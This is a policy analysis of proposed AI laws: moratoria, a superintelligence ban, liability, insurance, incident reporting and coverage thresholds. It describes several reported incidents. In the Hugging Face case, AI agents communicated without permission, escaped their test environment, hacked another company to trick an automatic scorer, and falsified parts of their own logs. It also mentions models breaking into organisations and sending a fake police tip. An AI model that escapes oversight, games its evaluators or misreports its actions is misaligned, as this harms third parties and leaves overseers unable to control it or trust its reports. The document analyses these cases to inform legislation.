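A construction ban leaves existing data centres running, and their owners can decide how to use them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer uses 20% of its compute for training and the rest for serving customers. Its hardware normally triples every year, and so does the efficiency of its training. Without a moratorium, its effective training compute therefore grows ninefold a year. A moratorium stops the growth in hardware but not the growth in efficiency, and the developer can also make a one-off switch of compute from customers to training:

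| Policy | Effective training after two years | Time to reach 81 times today's level |
|---|---|---|
| No moratorium | 81 times | 2 years |
| Moratorium | 9 times | 4 years |
| Moratorium, and the developer raises training to 80% of its compute | 36 times | 2.7 years |

In this example, the moratorium would delay a dangerous model by between eight months and two years, but wouldn't prevent it from being built. The delay could be valuable if researchers used the time well. It could also be longer than this estimate, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to efficiency gains. The ban on upgrades would help extend it too, since the bill's definition of a data centre includes its equipment, and replacing old chips with new ones might count as an upgrade.

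The definition is also unclear about smaller sites, because it covers any site that developers use to build or run AI models "at scale" without saying what that means. It covers other sites only if they are above 20 megawatts and have dense electrical equipment or liquid cooling. If an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a 20-megawatt site could hold about 14,000 of them, enough to finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in three weeks.

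A shortage of data centres would raise the price of compute, and frontier developers might be able to pay more than hospitals, universities and small businesses. It would also make existing data centres more valuable and prevent newcomers from building their own. This should concern anyone who blames the largest companies, because some of those companies own much of the existing capacity.

Developers could also train abroad. The sponsors tried to prevent this with a ban on exporting AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. The United States has a lot of influence over the chip supply, so the ban could slow foreign construction considerably. But it would not close existing foreign data centres, and China makes some AI chips itself.

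The export ban could also hinder a safety treaty. To count as comparable, a country would need laws like those in the table, including the ones on wealth, utility bills and union jobs. A government that accepted all of MIRI's limits might still be unable to buy American chips because of its labour law, which makes little sense if the aim is to prevent extinction.

### Local moratoria and ballot measures

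Local governments and voters have moved faster than Congress. By March, more than 100 communities had adopted moratoria on data centres and 12 states were considering statewide ones, according to the release announcing the Sanders bill. Crowell & Moring report that voters passed over 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in November's elections. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

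These votes are weak evidence that Americans want to stop superintelligence. People near a proposed data centre have good reasons to oppose it even if AI is perfectly safe. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites a poll in which 53% of Americans said they were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impacts, up from 41% a year earlier.

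A local refusal usually moves a data centre instead of preventing it. If half of all communities refuse, a company will have to approach two on average to find a site, and if nine in ten refuse, it will have to approach ten. Local opposition could delay construction a great deal once it became nearly universal, but until then it mostly protects the communities that refuse. For someone who blames companies for pushing burdens onto their neighbours, that protection is worth having for its own sake.

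### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on other advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, accuses "AI oligarchs" of building machines humans can't control.

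The language about oligarchs blames profit, but the measures follow from blaming the technology. Nothing in the sponsors' summary would change who owns AI companies or how they share their profits, which Sanders left to his wealth fund bill. In the same announcement, he also gives a technical reason for the ban, that the companies' leaders admit they don't fully understand the technology. The rhetoric doesn't weaken the remedy here, because a ban applies to developers whatever their motives.

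The proposed ban on superintelligence may not apply to the government, although in MIRI's view a superintelligence built by the Pentagon would be just as dangerous as one built by a company. The sponsors say that no "person or entity" may build superintelligence, but American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute doesn't include the federal government. The final law should therefore be explicit about whether the ban covers military laboratories.

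#### What counts as superintelligence

The sponsors changed their definition between announcing the bill and introducing it. The definition in Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covered systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

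The bill they introduced on 23 September is narrower. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system now has to beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or be able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The sponsors' summary in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* no longer mentions systems that are easy to modify.

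The early definition might have covered a model that was already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day the sponsors announced the bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. That term generally means AI that equals human reasoning, so if Brockman was right, Astra would have matched human performance and fallen under the ban.

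Whether Astra exceeds human performance depends on which humans the law compares it with. A model that beats an average adult at 70 tasks out of 100 but the leading experts at only 20 would be superintelligent by the first standard and far from it by the second. The result also depends on which tasks regulators choose, since today's models do much better at exam questions than at running a project for a month. The published summaries don't settle either point, even though a person could face 20 years in prison under the law.

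Nobody has shown that an existing model meets the other part of the definition, and regulators could not safely test for it.

The bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" may matter more. It includes a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Crowell & Moring also mention the ability to accelerate AI research, break into secured systems and keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. They treat these abilities as part of the definition of superintelligence, but the abilities look more like precursors.

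Existing models have several of these abilities. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without permission, Amodei says AI is already accelerating AI research, and chatbots can deceive people. Casar described the bill as banning systems with precursor characteristics. Taken literally, that could force companies to withdraw most of their best models. Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. Treating such abilities as warning signs would be much less drastic than a ban, and the new department would have to decide how worried to be.

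The sponsors also want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that companies could keep a model if they fixed it. That might work for knowledge of pathogens, but it would be much harder to prove that a developer had removed a model's ability to deceive.

#### The pause and what follows it

The pause would start at once and cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the department's secretary would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not yet been released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A licensing system would then replace the pause, requiring developers to get a charter from the department, submit their plans before development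 and get approval before deployment.

The yearly adjustment is a sensible way to keep the limit from eroding, provided the secretary lowers the threshold as training becomes more efficient. A secretary under pressure from the industry could raise it instead. A more immediate problem is that the rule against modifying models, read literally, would stop a developer from retraining a released model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably, unless the law made an exception for safety fixes.

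The end date also depends on the president, who would normally choose the secretary. An administration that wanted AI to advance quickly could fill the department's posts and write lenient rules within months, while one that wanted a longer pause could leave some posts empty.

Under the bill, people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which would force them to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. A rich developer could not avoid dissolution by paying, as it might with a daily fine.

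Unlike some other proposals, the ban on superintelligence has no fixed end date. In October 2025 Hinton, Prince Harry and the former White House adviser Steve Bannon backed a prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). MIRI's ban would also end if somebody solved the technical problem. Congress could repeal a permanent ban, but a conditional ban gives researchers a clearer target.

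Some employees of the leading developers support the bill. They include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz said the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

The Democrats' victory in November improves the bill's chances of a vote, but President Trump has said that "we will only encourage superintelligence" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Even with every Democrat in favor, the bill would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

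### Innovation and China

A pause would delay useful AI along with dangerous AI. Casar replies that his bill would not pause all systems and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. But the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is probably below what OpenAI used for GPT-4, so the pause would cover nearly all frontier work, including models that might help find new drugs.

Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much it reduces the danger. In the safety-spending example, a catastrophe would do $1,000bn of damage, so a year's delay that cost $20bn in lost benefits would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. A smaller cut would be enough for anyone who thinks extinction would be worse than a $1,000bn loss. But the delay makes AI safer only if someone uses the year to solve the technical problem or build institutions that can enforce a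 limit.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders think China's open-weight models make such pauses futile. They are right about models that are already public, because no American law can recall a file that people around the world have downloaded.

Their argument is weaker for models that don't exist yet. Developers in China also need large numbers of chips to train the next generation, and the United States and its allies can restrict the supply. Some of their progress may depend on studying American models, and if so, an American pause would slow them too. Neither effect would necessarily stop them. An American pause would probably gain some time, but China would use part of it to catch up.

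A treaty would deal with the objection more fully. Senator Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. Chips, like nuclear material, are easier to track than ideas. But the two sides in those negotiations could count each other's missiles without first agreeing on what a missile was. Parties to a treaty on superintelligence would need a shared definition of it, or a compute limit instead.

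It also matters whether a pause comes before or after an international agreement. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would start the American pause immediately and direct officials to seek international agreements afterwards. Casar said some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory pause without an agreement. If China's government mainly fears losing the race, an American pause could make it easier to persuade. If it mainly wants to win, the pause would give it a reason to negotiate slowly, and the United States would have done better to offer a pause in exchange for inspections.

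## Liability, incident reporting and whistleblower protection: remedies both explanations support

Liability lets developers decide which AI systems to build but legally requires them to pay for harm they cause. A ban, by contrast, requires lawmakers to decide in advance which systems nobody may build.

Critics of profit like liability because it turns an externality into a cost for the company. Liability can also appeal to people who blame the technology, because a developer's engineers know its models better than outsiders do, and liability lets those engineers choose the precautions instead of following a rule that officials wrote two years earlier.

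Liability has supporters in Washington who disagree about much else. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks think existing liability law works better than new rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Senator Josh Hawley wants a new law instead. He says he doesn't know whether AI threatens humanity's existence, but he objects to companies calling their products out of control while avoiding responsibility for the harm, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

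### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it was careless. The victim generally has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused a legally recognised injury, as Keith (2026) explains in *Panel*, a report on a Congressional Internet Caucus event. Under strict liability, the developer pays however careful it was. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

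The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, wants the law to treat frontier AI in the same way. It argues that developing frontier AI is highly risky even with safeguards, and that victims can't prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence about design and training.

The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that either rule can lead a company to take the right amount of care, but only strict liability makes it consider, when deciding whether to go ahead with an activity, the accidents that happen despite that care. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for those accidents. Under strict liability it pays for them, so it gives up the activity if they would cost more than it gains.

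The opening safety-spending example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the residual risk is 10% and courts accept $4.5bn of safety spending as reasonable care, which is what a developer responsible for all the damage would choose:

| Rule | Safety spending | Expected damages | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, and the developer takes reasonable care | $4.5bn | $0 | $4.5bn |
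| Strict liability, and the developer can pay for everything | $4.5bn | $101bn | $105.5bn |
| Strict liability, and the developer has only $50bn | $1.5bn | $6bn | $7.5bn |

Under a negligence rule, a developer that expects to gain $50bn goes ahead even though the expected damage is twice that. It has done everything a court could reasonably require, so other people bear the remaining risk.

Shavell also identified a drawback of strict liability, which is that potential victims who expect full compensation have less reason to limit their exposure. A business might neglect its computer security if it expected an AI developer to pay for any break-in. This drawback matters for ordinary hacking but much less for a pandemic, which few people could avoid.

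### When a developer can't pay

A company can't pay more than it owns. If a developer with $50bn causes a $1,000bn catastrophe, it pays 5% of the damage and goes bankrupt. This limit explains the 5% share in the opening example and why the developer there goes ahead for a gain of $50bn even at 10% residual risk. With these figures, strict liability stops the project only if the developer has about $450bn to lose.

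An incentive can therefore stop a project that is unsafe for purely technical reasons, even if nobody knows how to make it safer. This works only if someone can make the developer pay and the developer recognises how large the risk is.

The largest real developers have much more than $50bn at stake. Investors valued Anthropic at more than $2tn when it listed, and they would lose most of that if a catastrophe bankrupted it. But much of that value is expected future profit, which would disappear just as victims claimed compensation. The damage could also be far greater than $1,000bn. If courts valued each life at $10m, a pandemic that killed 10 million people would cost $100tn, about 50 times Anthropic's value.

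Developers can also try to pass liability to companies with less money. One major provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes by the provider's AI, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). A contract between two companies normally can't stop an outsider from suing either of them, but it can affect which one ends up paying. If that is a small business, it may owe far more than it can pay.

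Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that a court might divide the blame among the model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user who gave it a task. Open models make dividing the blame even harder. One solution is to let victims collect full damages from any company that shares the blame, as courts often do when several parties cause one injury. Victims would then sue the richest company, usually the developer or the cloud provider.

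### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to insure against a catastrophe before they train or release a model. An insurer covering the full $1,000bn in the example would charge at least the expected damages, about $101bn at 10% residual risk. The developer would have to pay this premium before anything went wrong, so it would drop the project. The insurer would also have a financial reason to inspect the developer's work.

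The panel that Keith covered discussed a version based on the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, each American reactor operator buys private insurance, and all the operators contribute if an accident costs more than the policy covers. Every operator therefore has a reason to care about the others' safety. That would be useful among AI companies, which now benefit when a rival has a setback.

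The act also limits the nuclear industry's liability for one accident to roughly $16bn. Copying that limit could make AI more dangerous. Even if the developer in the example had to pay all $16bn itself, it would have less to lose than the $50bn it risks without the limit, so it would cut its safety spending from $1.5bn to $0.4bn. At 1% residual risk, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 3% to about 7%.

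Insurance for the full damage may not exist at any price. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic warned of a catastrophic AI incident that would be uninsurable. Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and AI catastrophes have no such record. Insurers also rely on their customers' losses happening at different times, whereas copies of one model could fail everywhere at once. If no insurer offered full cover, a law requiring it would act as a ban. A law that accepted smaller policies would leave most of the damage uncovered.

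### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that when an AI system does a small amount of harm in a way that risked a catastrophe, courts should also charge the developer for that risk through punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. Courts normally reserve these for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement in such cases.

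Suppose, with invented figures, that a project has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1,000bn catastrophe and a one-in-20 chance of a minor escape that does $1m of damage. A developer with only $50bn couldn't pay for the other $950bn of the catastrophe, so it can ignore $950m of expected damage. If courts charged it an extra $19bn for the minor escape, its expected cost would rise by the same $950m, and it could afford to pay.

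A jury would find it hard to decide how close an incident came to disaster. If it thought the chance of catastrophe was one in 10,000, the right payment in this example would be $1.9bn. At one in 100, it would be $190bn, more than the developer has. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by at least a factor of 100, so the size of the payment could depend mostly on which experts the jury believed.

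American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be lawful, which suggests a limit of around $9m if an escape caused a $1m loss. The Court has sometimes also considered how much more harm the victim could have suffered. But most of the people a catastrophe would hurt would not be part of the lawsuit, and the Court doesn't allow juries to punish a company for harming people outside it.

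### Making owners pay

Shareholders normally lose only the value of their shares when a company fails. In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued that shareholders should also pay, in proportion to their holdings, for harm to outsiders that the company couldn't cover. The developer in the example would leave $950bn unpaid. An investor that owned 27% of the developer, roughly Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, would owe about $257bn and so would have a strong reason to monitor it.

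Collecting unpaid damages from thousands of small shareholders would be slow and expensive, and rich investors might sell their shares to people with few assets. If Senator Sanders's wealth fund owned half of every developer, taxpayers would owe half of the unpaid damages, and the people owed would often be taxpayers too.

Owner liability also fails if everyone dies, because nobody would be left to sue or pay. An insurer wouldn't charge for that risk, since it would never receive a claim. Near-miss damages could still work, but only if a smaller accident came first, because a court would award them while people were alive.

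In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability after the event is inadequate on its own and in certain respects "perverse". Ramakrishnan calls for government institutions or neutral experts with the power to check that developers are investigating and reducing risks before harm occurs. The limits on collecting damages support that conclusion for the worst catastrophes. When a developer can pay for the harm, liability still has the advantage that it doesn't require officials who understand the model.

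### The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acted on its own. Stanciuc reports Weil's worry that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted. However, Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) notes that one part of the act has a recklessness standard, which might apply to a company that deliberately disabled a model's safeguards while leaving the model connected to outside networks.

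On 1 October 2026, Senator Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to make responsibility for hacking clearer. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes three main provisions:

- Someone who knowingly runs an AI agent would be answerable under the hacking law if the agent recklessly caused damage or loss.
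- A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop developers and operators from committing or attempting a hacking offence.

Hawley's bill makes a developer liable only if its safeguards were unreasonable, so it is closer to negligence than to strict liability, even though he sums up his approach as "if you break it, you pay for it". The bill should make developers more careful about hacking, but it would not make them pay for harm that occurs despite reasonable precautions.

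The criminal penalties partly address the problem of limited assets, because a bankrupt company's executives can still go to prison. Murphy says that is the intention. But prosecutors would have to prove what the developer knew or should have known, and a prison sentence doesn't compensate anyone.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which she released in October, goes further. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A company attacked by an AI agent would therefore not need to find out which of the developer's precautions had failed. On Shavell's reasoning, the Act could also persuade a careful developer to abandon a project it couldn't make safe, provided the developer had enough money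 to lose.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability law to AI. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, private parties and federal and state attorneys general could sue over problems such as defective design or failure to warn users. Letting officials sue is useful when an AI system costs a million people $20 each, because few of them would hire a lawyer to recover $20.

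### Why both sides want incident reports

A victim can't sue without knowing who caused the harm. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Two of the three hadn't noticed, according to Mondaq. Dickinson Wright describes a May attack involving hundreds of packages on RubyGems, a software registry. Independent researchers only later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI has said it is investigating.

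Critics of the profit motive want compulsory reporting because a company may hide a failure in order to protect its sales. People who blame the technology worry more that the company may not know about the failure. Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, which suggests that a report can help even developers who aren't hiding failures to find them.

Senators heard both arguments at a hearing on 30 September. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and how well safeguards work, so that others could learn from them. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was more concerned about trust, dismissed the White House Accord's "morally binding" promises because companies could stop keeping them, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*.

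On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The group said it would not tolerate "delayed notification". A statute would be clearer, because it could define an incident, set a deadline and specify the penalty for missing it.

### Why employees need protection

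Incident reports depend on a company admitting what happened. Employees can reveal what the company leaves out, or warn officials about a danger before it becomes an incident. An engineer who thinks managers have misread a worrying test result may be right even if the managers honestly disagree.

Speaking up can cost employees money. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice, but employees may still fear losing their jobs and future shares, especially when a few companies do most of the hiring in their field.

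Many whistleblower laws protect people who report a crime or a broken regulation. These laws don't help much with AI, because building or releasing a dangerous model may be legal. A useful law therefore has to protect people who report a serious danger even when no law has been broken.

### How the reporting and whistleblower rules compare

California and the European Union already require developers to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January:

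| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
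| Whistleblower protection | Staff who assess or manage critical safety risks | No special protection, only general state employment law | A separate directive covers employees, contractors and former staff |

The EU's deadline is vague, but its voluntary code of practice gives developers between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the kind of harm. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's normal one. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face two days after reaching the open internet, so even a 72-hour report could have come too late to help it. The report might still have warned other developers to check their own tests.

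California protects a wide range of disclosures, but only by a narrow group of employees. Someone on the safety team can tell the state attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. An accountant who reported the same evidence might not be protected. The European directive covers the accountant too, but it mainly protects people who report breaches of EU law. Combining California's rule on what can be reported with Europe's rule on who can report it would close both gaps.

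California also keeps incident reports out of its public records and publishes only anonymised summaries. This protects security details and may encourage developers to be frank, but it gives other companies less to learn from than Painter wants.

### Proposals for a national reporting law

Incident reporting has support even in industry. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reports and liability rules. Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to report major incidents to the Commerce Department and would protect whistleblowers. The bill would also override some state reporting laws, according to Baker Botts, so its effect would depend partly on whether the federal rules were stricter than the state laws they replaced.

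A June draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte would send reports to state as well as federal regulators and extend protection against retaliation nationwide, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A framework by Senator Maria Cantwell would require prompt reports when developers lose control of agents, critical safeguards fail or AI improves itself unsafely. Representative Deborah Ross's AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act relies on voluntary reports, Crowell & Moring explain. Such reports could help companies share newly discovered weaknesses but would do little about a company that wants to keep one secret.

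Any national law would also have to deal with a conflict between reporting and liability. In the near-miss example, a developer that admitted a minor escape would owe an extra $19bn. California's law caps penalties at $1m per violation, so a developer with even a one-in-ten chance of keeping the escape secret would save money on average by hiding it. If the chance of discovery were one in two, the penalty for hiding the escape would have to exceed $19bn to make admitting it cheaper. Protecting whistleblowers helps by making discovery more likely.

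Aviation offers a partial answer. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations through a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. Congress could similarly tell courts to reduce near-miss damages when a developer reports an incident promptly. Victims could still claim their actual losses in full.

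## Which developers and events a law covers: how a wrong diagnosis misdirects legislation

A law's coverage test determines which developers and events are subject to its rules about reports, audits and licences. A developer outside the test can ignore the rest of the law, however strict it is.

A coverage test also implies a view of where the danger comes from. A law that covers companies with more than $500m in revenue implies that the danger comes from large sellers, while one that covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or models that can help someone make a weapon, implies that it comes from powerful models. Lawmakers may choose a revenue test for practical reasons without believing that profit causes AI risk, but their law will still not cover a dangerous developer that sells nothing.

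The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, might not have covered the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. In August, Lieu said Congress had to pass it that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

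### What happened at Hugging Face

The breach began while OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software weaknesses. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products.

The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and eventually broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly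 to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

OpenAI earned nothing from this behaviour, which it traced to four patterns: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. The technical diagnosis predicts failures like these, in which training rewards something other than what the developer wanted.

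The company's management also contributed. One team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Commercial haste might explain these failures, but so might ordinary miscommunication in a large organisation.

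### Whether the AI Kill Switch Act would have applied

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917 in the U.S. Congress, would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) within 15 days. After an incident, DHS could order a company to restrict a system or shut it down. A company falls under the bill if it meets all these conditions:

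- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100m at American cloud prices.
- It offers the system to others through an online service or something similar.
- It earned at least $500m from the system, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

OpenAI's research model probably meets the first condition, given its scale. It fails the other two because OpenAI did not offer it to customers or earn anything from it.

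DHS could still argue that the bill covers the model. The definition of a covered system includes only the computing test, while the customer and revenue tests help define a covered company. OpenAI might therefore qualify because of an older model that sells well, and then have duties for every large system it runs, released or not. Broadband Breakfast, however, reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties. The sponsors could settle this by adding a sentence about unreleased models.

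The revenue test could also miss products. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part in the breach and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. If each model counts as a separate system, no model can meet the revenue test in the year it comes out. By the following January, its developer may have replaced it, as OpenAI did when it launched Astra less than three months after GPT-5.6. Treating all of ChatGPT as one system would avoid this problem, but the bill doesn't say whether DHS should do that.

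#### The exception for testing

The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The exception has a sensible purpose, because developers might run fewer tests if they had to report every failure they provoked. But the breach began in a test, so OpenAI could have claimed it had nothing to report.

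DHS could reply that the agents were no longer in a test once they reached another company's servers. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI had lost control of this environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could disagree.

The agents' earlier behaviour is harder to excuse as testing. They first exchanged messages and reached the internet during training runs in May and June, and training a model is not obviously a test of it. If DHS had treated that behaviour as a loss of control, the 15-day reporting period would have started in late May, when an OpenAI team noticed it, and the report would have been due by mid-June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

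An early report was probably the bill's best chance of preventing the breach. OpenAI could already shut its agents down, and it began to do so on 19 July after a security alert. By then the main attack on Hugging Face was about a week old. DHS would also have needed a warning to act sooner, since it can order a shutdown only after deciding that an incident has occurred.

The posted text of the bill is dated 13 July, so its drafters could not have known what OpenAI would disclose eight days later. OpenAI had asked its models to attack software, but had not asked them to attack Hugging Face. The drafters could now fix the exception by limiting it to behaviour that testers set out to provoke and whose effects stay inside the test environment.

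DHS couldn't make that change itself. The bill requires the department to update its definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so DHS could relax or remove the revenue test. But it can't change the definition of an incident, which contains the exception for testing, or cover a company that provides a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

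Failures during testing happen often enough to matter. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. A law that excludes testing would give regulators no right to hear about some of the 44.

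#### How other laws would treat the same event

Illinois's SB 315 has a narrower exception. In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is hurt, which didn't happen here. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

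The breach might have qualified in this way. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as though they had run different commands. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not falsified records.

The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt, so the breach would almost certainly qualify.

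### The thresholds compared

Most American frontier safety proposals combine a test of the model with a test of the developer's size. Anthropic (2026) set out its preferred test in a June policy framework and wrote the framework's ideas into a draft bill. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* describes the approaches of Illinois, California and New York as functionally the same.

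| Law or proposal | Test of the model | Test of size | What brings a developer in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing power worth more than $100m | At least $500m from the system in the previous year | Both tests, and offering the system to others |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over three years, more than $50m in revenue and at least $1bn of AI development spending | Both tests, for a "large" developer's duties |
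| Anthropic's June framework | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than $500m a year in AI revenue, or more than $1bn a year in AI research spending | The model test and either size test |
| Illinois's SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500m in revenue in the previous year | Both tests for full duties, the model test alone for lighter ones |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500m in revenue in the previous year | As in Illinois |
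| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500m in revenue in the previous year | As in Illinois |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | None | The model test, or a decision by the European Commission |
| Sanders's wealth fund bill | None | $200m a year from AI businesses | The size test alone |

A model above the European threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its capabilities or number of users.

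The FRONTIER Act also has a higher tier for "very large" developers, which must hire a licensed verifier. These developers have more than $5bn in revenue and have spent at least $10bn on AI development over three years. The bill grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft included a revenue threshold in its definition of a frontier developer, so a laboratory with no sales might not have counted as one.

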